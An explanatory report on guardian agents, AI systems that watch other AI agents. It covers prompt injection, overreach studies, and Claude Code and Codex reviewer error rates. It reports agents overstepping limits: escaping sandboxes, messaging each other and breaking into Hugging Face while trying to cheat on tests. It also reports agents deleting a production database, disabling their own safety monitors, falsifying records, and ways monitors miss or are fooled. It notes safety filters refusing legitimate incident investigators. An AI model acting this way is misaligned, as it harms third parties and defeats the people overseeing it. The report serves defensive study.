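# Using AI agents to secure other AI agents: the case for caution, independent controls and separation of duties

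## AI agents and how they are attacked

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act on other systems over many steps. A language model alone only produces text, so it can explain how to repair a fault in a website but needs these tools to make the repair itself. Companies use agents to write and test software, answer customers, sort email and look up records. Each of these jobs gives a program that nobody can fully predict some access to things of value. Companies and governments have therefore begun to use other AI agents to watch, check, restrain or repair the ones that do the work. The research firm Gartner calls these guardian agents, and the name is now in general use.

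### What an agent consists of

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes a typical job for an agent as reviewing a bug report, writing and testing a fix, submitting the patch and asking a person to look it over. Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that the checkout page applies a discount twice, and a programmer hands the report to an agent.

The model works out what to do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides this work into planning, which breaks the task into steps, and acting, which carries out each step. In simple agents one model does both. Either way, the model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the programmer's request and a list of available tools into one long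 text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a few words naming a tool, such as the one that opens bug reports. The harness runs that tool, adds the customer's report to the end of the text and passes it all back. The model then requests the checkout code, which the harness fetches and adds too. This loop may repeat dozens of times as the agent edits a file, runs the shop's tests, reads the failures and edits again. It then submits the patch and messages the programmer.

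Some tools only fetch information, while others change something, such as by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. The bug-fixing agent needs both kinds, and many coding agents have a general command tool because it saves building a separate tool for every task. A general command tool also lets the agent run arbitrary code, which NVIDIA's red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, rank as the highest-impact risk in any agent that an attacker can reach.

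To submit its patch, the agent also needs a credential, which is a secret, such as a password or digital key, that proves its holder is allowed into a system. Anyone who steals a credential can usually use it just as the owner would. The red team found agents that stored these secrets in plain text, and could often extract them through the agent's own chat window.

Because the long text disappears when the job ends, many agents also keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions, which the harness brings back when they seem relevant. Our shop's agent might have noted that one test always fails and does not matter. If that note is wrong, or an attacker planted it, the agent carries the error into later jobs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, warns that an agent can keep acting on a false premise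 long after its source is gone.

Finally, the log is a running record of what a program did and when. An agent's log should include each tool call, with its input and output. Because the agent's actions pass through the harness, the harness is a natural place to keep the log and to stop an action before it happens.

### Prompt injection and why it persists

The model received the customer's bug report in the same stream of text as the programmer's request. If the report contains a sentence telling the agent to do something else, the agent may do it. This attack is called prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The injection is direct when a user types the text in, and indirect when the agent retrieves it from a web page, document or tool result. Indirect injection is the greater worry for most businesses because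 the attacker needs no access to the agent. Anything an outsider could have written is untrusted content, which for a coding agent includes bug reports, web pages, other people's code and quite possibly the logs.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old in which someone types commands in SQL, the language that databases use, into a web form. Engineers prevent it by sending their own command and the customer's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models allow no such fix. A model processes instructions and data in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In his example, a candidate hides a request for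 approval in a CV, and the recruiter's AI tool for scoring CVs grants it. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Developers try to separate instructions from other text by labelling each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and by training models to obey users and treat what tools return only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how those labels affect a model internally. It put different labels on identical passages and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When the classifiers were then applied to text whose label and style disagreed, text that sounded like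 a user's request registered as one, even if it was labelled as tool output. The measure also predicted real failures. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model was least confused about the speaker and 70% of the time when it was most confused. On this account, models that resist well-known attacks have mostly learned to recognise those attacks, which is little help against a new one.

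*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that tested how often attacks on agents succeed. The security firm Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Some 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message to the user gave no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

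Those figures may overstate or understate the risk from real attackers. The contestants could see the agent's conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-step attacks. Ten of the models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and newer models have since replaced most of them. But even a success rate of half a percent is one attempt in 200, and an attacker who can send 200 emails may need only one to work. Successes also continued at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition.

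Newer products are still vulnerable. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports tests run in October by Forever Security, which had found a planted file on a customer's computer. OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Code fell for a different attack, which exposed the user's login, about half the time. A real attacker wrote the file aimed at Codex, and Forever's researchers wrote the one aimed at Claude Code. The firm sells protection against such attacks, and each file targeted a single product, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a typical attack succeeds.

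Stronger security instructions help protect an agent, but they are not an adequate defence. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) describes a study by Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh in which such instructions cut the success rate of single-message attacks on a coding agent from 19.48% to 2.60%. Attacks spread over several exchanges still succeeded 46.88% of the time, down from 75%.

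### Hijacking, overreach and mistakes

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Three sources of harm need separate names because they call for different remedies. In a hijacking, an outsider steers the agent, as when the shop's agent sends a database password to whoever wrote the bug report. In overreach, the agent exceeds its task without anyone telling it to, as when it fixes the discount and then deletes some old files it assumed were unneeded. An agent can also make an ordinary mistake, such as writing a patch that removes every discount in the shop.

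In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless tasks, in about 7,500 runs overall. They measured overreach by counting the runs in which the agent changed something, or read something sensitive, outside what the request allowed. One task was to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. Three of the four products deleted another file in the folder, which looked old but held the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

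Across the whole set, the three products that let the agent proceed by default overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands and 27.7% inside Claude Code. The software around the model made more difference than the choice of model. This is encouraging because developers can change that software without retraining the model.

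Wording also mattered, though less consistently. In a set of 76 paired tasks, Qu and colleagues removed the sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and the rate for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. For another model, GLM-4.6, it rose from zero to 17.1%, but that effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a broader test that also varied other features of the task. The absolute rates may be somewhat high, because fixed rules scored the runs, and a person who rechecked 50 of them rejected about a quarter of the rules' positive verdicts. Almost no other measurements exist. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only one paper under this heading.

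Some cases have occurred outside the laboratory. IT-Online reported that a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in April 2026, although the agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions. OpenAI has acknowledged that several of its models went beyond their assigned tasks during security tests and gained access to other organisations' systems.

Ordinary mistakes attract less attention than attacks and may be more common. A benchmark by Weipeng Jiang and others, cited by Qu and colleagues, tests how models handle emoticons, which they can misread as part of a file path or command. Over 3,757 test cases, the models went wrong 38.6% of the time on average, and more than 90% of the failures were silent, meaning that the command ran without an error but did the wrong thing. The test cases were built to provoke the mistake, so the rate in daily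 use must be far lower, but silent failures would raise no alarm there either.

A filter that looks for malicious text can catch some hijackings but not overreach, which involves no malicious text. The shop's tests may catch a broken discount but miss a leaked password. Even after an incident, the cause is often unclear. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs in October 2026, and that the company could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or had some tendency to evade monitoring.

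### Limiting what an agent can reach

Some precautions work whatever the cause. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. The shop's agent gets the checkout code but no customer records, and its credential expires when the job is done. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. The agent can test its patch there on a copy of the shop. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection that does little harm inside a tight sandbox could leak data or alter systems if the agent had wide access to files and stored credentials.

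Both precautions make an agent less useful, and neither can be complete. An agent allowed to change the checkout code can also break it, or insert a flaw on an attacker's behalf, without exceeding its permissions. Someone therefore has to check how the agent uses its legitimate access. Dziemian and colleagues judge the records of an agent's actions too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, and the Forum says much the same about systems in which many agents work in parallel.

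A guardian agent could read all of it, at any hour. But it would also be a language model in a harness, with its own tools and credentials, and to judge the shop's agent it would have to read much of what that agent read, including the customer's bug report. NVIDIA's red team report that attackers routinely get past a second model assigned to judge the first. NVIDIA has an interest here, since it lists its own sandbox software among the remedies, but David C, who has no product to promote, also puts limits enforced by ordinary software ahead of attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. If an agent cannot be fully trusted, what are the benefits and risks of using another agent to guard it?

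## Why companies want AI agents to guard other AI agents

The first argument for guardian agents is the amount of work to check. A busy agent acts faster than a person can read, and a large company may soon run thousands of agents at once. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan says that "humans cannot keep up with the potential for errors and malicious activities" (Gartner, 2025). A guardian can read about as fast as the agent it checks can act, and a company can run as many copies of the guardian as it is willing to pay for.

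### How much work checking by hand would take

Suppose, for illustration, that each agent does 20 jobs a day and each job takes 50 tool calls, for a total of 1,000 calls. If a human reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each call, reviewing one agent's daily calls takes a little over eight hours. With reviewers spending seven hours a day on this work, the company would need to hire about 1.2 reviewers for every agent.

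The number of agents matters most. AgilePoint, which sells software for running and governing agents, cites Gartner research estimating that the typical Fortune 500 company has fewer than 15 agents today and will have more than 150,000 by 2028. On the assumptions above, a company would need the following staff for each number of agents.

| What people review | Reviewers for 15 agents | Reviewers for 150,000 agents |
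|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 179,000 |
| Only actions that change something (assumed to be one in ten) | 2 | 18,000 |
| A random 1% of actions | less than one | 1,800 |

If something picked out the riskiest tenth of actions, the two reviewers at the company with 15 agents could keep up, but the company with 150,000 agents would still have too many to review. Reviewing a random sample would take less work, but it would miss any single harmful action 99 times out of 100. The forecast of 150,000 agents is questionable because it implies a ten-thousandfold increase in about two years. But even a company with 1,000 agents would need about 1,200 people to read every action, or about 400 if they spent only ten seconds on each.

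Checking every action before it happens would also cancel much of the benefit of using agents. A job with 50 actions would spend 25 minutes waiting for approval, even if the reviewer had nothing else to do. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* accordingly tells companies to rethink any strategy that relies mainly on a person checking what AI does. (People also tire and approve things they should not, which makes the 30-second reviewer look generous.)

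The arithmetic shows that software has to do most of the checking, but not that the software has to be an AI agent. An ordinary program can pick out every command that deletes a file or sends an email, at almost no cost, and it is immune to prompt injection. So supporters of guardian agents also have to show what ordinary programs miss.

### Actions that nobody thought to forbid

An ordinary program checks actions against rules that somebody has to write in advance, and that person may not anticipate everything an agent could do. In *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, an article for the news site Axios, Bomey and Sabin (2026) report that an AI executive compared this problem to stopping a teenager from sneaking out at night. Parents can forbid using the doors, the garage and the windows, but few would think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall.

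The online shop's bug-fixing agent poses a milder version of the same problem. Its developers can easily write a rule against deleting the customer database. But a list of forbidden commands can't determine whether the agent should delete an old-looking file, because that depends on what the file contains and what the programmer asked for. A language model can read the request, the file and the command together and judge whether the deletion makes sense. This judgment is most useful for catching overreach and mistakes.

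Developers can list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. Least privilege and sandboxes both work this way, so developers don't have to foresee everything they should forbid. But an agent needs some permissions to work, and it may use them in ways the developer didn't expect, as happened to OpenAI in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes without general internet access and that each was supposed to work alone. But they could reach one shared internal service, which supplied software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used the service to reach the internet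 and leave messages for one another.

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the records: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. More than 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours of the first message. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. These agents stole credentials and reached private data.

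Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for clues about how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and they do not seem to have been interested in Hugging Face itself. Some agents noticed that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential details from the report.

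OpenAI's staff were much slower than its agents. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

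A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, cites this delay as evidence that agents can outpace the institutions meant to oversee them. That is a fair reading of what happened in July, but a person had already seen the behaviour in May, and the warning did not lead anyone to stop the tests. An alert from a guardian agent could also have failed to stop them. OpenAI now requires staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants software to shut down the worst cases automatically.

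Supporters also argue that defenders must use agents because attackers already do. The incident supports this argument less than it first seemed to, because the intruder turned out to be another company's test, not a criminal. Still, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that an agent system carried out the whole intrusion, whereas earlier attackers had used AI to write code or phishing emails. Fortune (2026) thought it was among the first real examples of such an attack. OpenAI expects other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and some criminals will very likely use them. That is a good reason to prepare, but it does not show how common such attacks are now.

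### How Hugging Face used AI to respond

Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model in its monitoring system sorts security alerts to separate real signals from noise, and a pattern in those alerts revealed the intrusion. Staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The estimate is plausible, since one person spending 30 seconds on each entry would need about 20 working days to read the log once. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and its agents with detecting and stopping the activity.

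Staff first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked it because it was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Bomey and Sabin identify the blocked model as Anthropic's Mythos. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

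Anthropic had a reason for its filters, since a model that helps anyone who claims to be investigating an attack will also help attackers. But a company that relies on one supplier's model for its defence may lose that model during an emergency. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing in advance a model that the company can run on its own machines. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this advice because its business is distributing such models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also tells security teams to plan for refusals, and SANS, a security training organisation, has no similar interest.

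AI did not prevent the damage. The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend and collected credentials. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the earlier warning may have gone unread.

### Who proposes guardian agents, and who sells them

Gartner has done much to define the market for guardian agents. In June 2025 it forecast that they would make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. It described three kinds: reviewers, which check what AI systems produce; monitors, which track what agents do so that a person or another system can follow up; and protectors, which change or block actions as they happen.

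In February 2026 Gartner followed this with a market guide, an overview for companies considering a new type of product. The Hacker News (2026) published a summary by Orchid Security, which sells identity controls for agents. In the guide, Gartner argues that companies will need guardians that are independent of the platforms their agents run on. A cloud provider can monitor agents inside its own systems, but it cannot follow them when they call outside tools or pass work to an agent elsewhere. If the shop used one company's agent to fix code and another's to answer customers, neither supplier's guardian would see both agents.

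Gartner, the firm that has promoted guardian agents most visibly, does not suggest relying on them alone. In its guide, quoted by IT Brew (2026), Gartner warns that without independent safeguards, supervisory agents "could inadvertently introduce new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges". It recommends monitoring guardian agents in real time and recording their actions in logs that nobody can alter.

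Gartner's forecasts are uncertain. According to an unsigned set of notes on the guide, titled *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, Gartner expects guardian agents to make up at least 6% of the market in 2030, worth more than $3 billion a year. AgilePoint repeats the $3 billion figure but not the percentage. If the notes are accurate, Gartner roughly halved its forecast in eight months, although both figures are minimums and may not count the same products. IT Brew reports that companies now spend less than 1% of their agent budgets on guardians, and that Gartner expects this to reach 5 to 7% by 2028. The guide describes current deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots".

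Demand for agents could also be lower than expected. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027, 40% of large organisations will demote or withdraw autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after something goes wrong. Suppliers can use this prediction to sell guardian agents, but a cautious buyer might respond by deploying fewer agents, which would leave less work to check.

By September 2026 the wider industry was making the argument more strongly. Bomey and Sabin report that executives and researchers see more AI as the surest way to solve the security problems AI has created. They want AI to help write the limits on agents, investigate and stop misbehaving agents, secure other systems and build safer environments for training models. The article followed news that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, when the public had heard of only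 dozens. Nvidia had just announced a platform for monitoring and quarantining agents. Bomey and Sabin add that people must still set the goals, and that some security teams are already overwhelmed by the choice of products.

Most of the companies making this case sell some part of the remedy:

- Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have all introduced AI models for security work, and Palo Alto Networks has a service that uses AI to find flaws and recommend fixes.
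- Orchid and AgilePoint both appear in the market guide as suppliers, and AgilePoint gives away copies of the guide to attract customers.
- Nvidia sells the chips that guardian agents run on. Brad Gastwirth, an analyst quoted by Bomey and Sabin, points out that a security agent running beside a working agent creates computing work that did not exist before.
- Deloitte, a consultancy, promotes guardian agents with an example from loan processing.

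Gartner does not sell guardian agents, but it sells advice to the companies that make them and to potential buyers. Gartner (2026) expects spending on all products for securing AI to rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027. Because suppliers stand to gain from this spending, a supplier's claim that customers need its product is weak evidence on its own. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the workload argument, so it does not depend on trusting suppliers.

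Governments have also promoted AI for cyber defence. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Those systems protect ordinary software and do not watch other agents. Official advice on agents is more cautious. In *Don’t Anoint the Agents*, a post on his security blog, Trent (2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners advise organisations to start with low-risk uses and not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. A guardian that watches all of a company's agents, and can stop them, may need that kind of access.

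### What the benefits amount to so far

None of these parties offers an independent figure for how many incidents a guardian agent prevents or how much money it saves. Hugging Face's comparison of hours with days is its own estimate from a single case. Trent writes that organisations that use AI heavily in security have cut the cost of breaches, but gives no number. He is sympathetic to the idea of guardian agents and thinks security teams need some way to cut off an agent at machine speed. But he objects to stacking one unpredictable system on another, because every added agent is another thing to monitor.

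OpenAI has the most specific evidence. It already had monitors, which are models that read an agent's reasoning and raise an alarm, but it had not switched them on for the tests that led to the attack. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But by then OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring. It also does not report how often the monitors would have raised a false alarm, and without that rate, catching this attack does not show that they can distinguish attacks from normal activity.

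OpenAI got a more striking result from a different safeguard, the ordinary ChatGPT harness with its standing instructions. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure while attempting the same kind of task. Running the model in that harness could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. This figure also comes from OpenAI, and it may not carry over to other tasks. Still, it suggests that a company should look at the software and instructions around its working agents before it pays for a second set of agents to watch them.

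The outside investigation shows that AI reviewers can be useful but can't be fully trusted. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 extremely long records, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits, part of which went on experiments. They describe their agents as "often-unreliable", and one of their automatic classifiers was so poor at separating two kinds of cheating that they merged the categories. They also found that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation, so a guardian that trusted those records would sometimes have judged a command that never ran.

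## How a guardian agent works and what it misses

Throughout a job, a guardian agent repeatedly observes an action the working agent has taken or proposes to take, judges whether it is acceptable, acts on that judgment and records the result. Each step depends on the one before, so the guardian can't respond to an action it never sees, however good its judgment is.

### Observing and judging

A guardian can observe the messages an agent receives, the tools it calls, the results they return and the logs the surrounding software keeps. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks at five points: when an agent loads its software and settings, reads something, writes to its memory, forms a plan and acts. Each check takes in one kind of material and passes on a label or a decision. The check on reading, for instance, takes in web pages, files and tool results. It labels each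 one with its source and can hold back or rewrite a suspicious passage before the model reads it.

Showing a guardian more information can make it less effective. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model that reviews Claude Code's actions got worse at catching overreach when it could also read the agent's own messages and the results of its tools. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to persuade the reviewer. Tool results may also contain an attacker's text. But without them, if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

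The simplest way for a guardian to miss an action is for the action never to reach it, or for the guardian to read the wrong log. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, some of them behind a gate, an ordinary program that refuses forbidden requests before they reach a service. The gate refused one agent seven times during a single step. The gate's log recorded the refusals, but the service's log recorded nothing because the requests never arrived. A guardian that read only the service's log would have concluded that the agent had behaved well.

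After observing an action, a guardian can judge it in several ways. A fixed rule takes the text of the action and returns yes or no, but it fails on anything its author did not foresee. A small classifier, a model trained to sort examples into categories, takes a piece of text and returns a label or score, such as how likely a web page is to contain an injection. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run but tend to fail on examples unlike their training data. A prompted language model takes a written policy, the user's request and the proposed action, and returns a decision, usually with a reason. It can handle cases that no rule mentions, but it is slower, costs more and may misread what the user allowed.

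Most real guardians combine these methods, using rules for the obvious cases and a language model for the rest. The model checks only the actions that the rules leave undecided, so even a better model can't catch a harmful action that a too permissive rule has already allowed.

### Acting and recording

A guardian's judgment is useful only if it leads to a response. The mildest response is to warn a person or the working agent that something looks wrong. A guardian with more power can block an action, revoke the agent's credentials or quarantine a file so that nothing else can use it. It may also be able to stop the whole run or restore an earlier state. Zhang and colleagues include most of these powers in their final check, along with a requirement that a person approve certain actions.

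A guardian's response can be too weak or too strong. When Claude Code splits a job among several agents, a reviewer reads the full history of what each agent did when it returns its work. If the history looks suspicious, the reviewer still passes the work on, with a warning that the receiving agent may ignore. But blocking too much stops useful work and encourages people to switch the guardian off. A guardian that can revoke access or delete files can also do serious damage if it makes a mistake or an attacker gains control of it.

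The record should contain what the guardian saw, what it decided and why, and what happened next. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's account of OpenAI's Codex, describes how each review produces a risk score, a risk level and a written reason. If a review takes too long, Codex blocks the action. OpenAI's documentation for this feature, *Auto-review*, adds that Codex reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the working agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe. Investigators also need this distinction, because many timeouts suggest that the reviewer is overloaded, whereas many refusals suggest that the agent is misbehaving.

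Guardians also use records in later checks. An odd sentence in a web page, an unexpected note in memory and an unusual plan might each be too weak a sign to justify stopping an agent. In Zhang and colleagues' design, each check adds its evidence to a shared record, so a later check can act on all three signs together. This fails if the guardian records only its refusals, because its worst mistakes are among the actions it approved. It also fails if the working agent can edit the record.

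### Before, during or after the action

Guardians also differ in when they work, which largely determines the harm they can prevent.

| When the guardian works | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Approve it, refuse it or ask a person | Slows the agent and may judge each step in isolation |
| During the run | Raise an alarm, pause the agent or revoke its access | Some harm may happen before the alarm |
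| After the run | Work out what happened and who was affected | Cannot prevent harm from that run |
| As automatic repair | Restore files, reverse settings or patch a fault | Cannot recall data that has already leaked |

Requiring approval before each action offers the best chance of preventing harm. The Indian Express describes a basic version from METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One AI system, the monitor, reads each proposed action and, if the action looks harmful, pauses the agent and asks a person to decide. METR found that this can fail if the action falls outside the monitor's criteria, the monitor never receives it, the agent disguises it, or the person wrongly clears it.

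A guardian that watches the whole run can detect patterns that no single action reveals, such as repeated searches for passwords. It can also let harmless work continue during its review. But an agent can delete a database in one command, so this variant is suited to catching harm that builds up over time.

An investigation after an incident can draw on everything in the record, but it can be very expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to search 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for earlier incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents, and many of them might not have found out otherwise.

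Automatic repair works best where an earlier version exists. A guardian can restore yesterday's code within seconds if the shop's agent breaks the checkout page, but if the agent has emailed customer records to a stranger, the guardian can only cancel its credentials and limit further damage. Repair also requires permission to change the system, whereas an investigator can usually work from a copy.

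### One command in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both offer an automatic approval mode, in which a model replaces the person who would otherwise approve risky commands. Suppose the programmer at the online shop tells the agent to fix the discount and "clean up afterwards". The agent fixes the discount, then finds a folder of files that look old outside the project and proposes a command to delete it.

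In Claude Code, the reviewing model did not check the agent's earlier steps. Fixed rules allow the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the project, since the programmer can inspect and undo those edits later. Shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, mostly go to the reviewer. The reviewer, originally Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, receives the programmer's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the folder's contents or the agent's reasons for deleting it.

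The reviewer first gives a one-word answer, and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most commands pass at this stage. If the answer is to block, the same model reasons through the case before making a final decision. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user has approved it. "Clean up afterwards" does not mention this folder, so the reviewer should refuse. If it does, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

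Codex runs its agent in a sandbox. The agent can act without review inside the sandbox, but must ask to go beyond its limits, for example to delete a folder outside its permitted area. A second Codex agent then reviews the request. It reads the user's messages, the working agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has clearly authorised them.

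If the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result another way. The agent must find a much safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's own use of auto-review with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and received no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

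If the old files in our example were inside the project folder, Claude Code would normally still send the deletion command to its reviewer, while Codex would usually let it run because it stayed within the sandbox. Codex's reviewer therefore judges fewer actions, though it gets a fuller view of those it does judge. That narrower coverage matters for the test in which coding agents deleted the only copy of some live credentials, because everything they deleted was in the folder they had permission to tidy.

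### Published error rates

Both developers have published figures on how often these reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds several later tests to the company's original results. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions a safeguard lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops or flags.

| Product | What the reviewer had to judge | Cases | Error rate |
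|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |
| Claude Code | Real cases of overreach | 52 | 17% missed |
| Claude Code | Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands from a study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Claude Code | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not given | 7% missed, down from 12% |
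| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | Not given | 0.9% refused |
| Codex | Artificial cases of overreach | Not given | 9.7% missed |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections | Not given | 0.7% missed |
| Codex | A hard set of monitoring tests | Not given | 3.9% missed |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to everyday use, because it comes from actions Claude Code actually tried to take. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the reviewer, which may make the result look better than it should. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing.

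Anthropic chose to accept some of these misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The quick one-word check alone missed 6.6% of the real cases but stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second look cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

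An outside test produced a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in a test of 128 scenarios where the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which the reviewer doesn't check. The result shows how much a miss rate depends on the choice of cases, so 81% shouldn't be read as the rate for ordinary use. Anthropic has since given its reviewer more information, such as whether code is being sent somewhere public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

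OpenAI's low miss rate for prompt injection, 0.7%, also depends on which attacks are counted. That figure covers only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate rose to 9.8%, although they say most of the added misses were not serious. They also caution that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer should not be treated as a guarantee.

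Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from a testing company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks worked against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer switched on. This difference is limited evidence about the reviewers, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without one, leaving almost nothing for the reviewer to catch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without a reviewer was 19.03%, so Codex's reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

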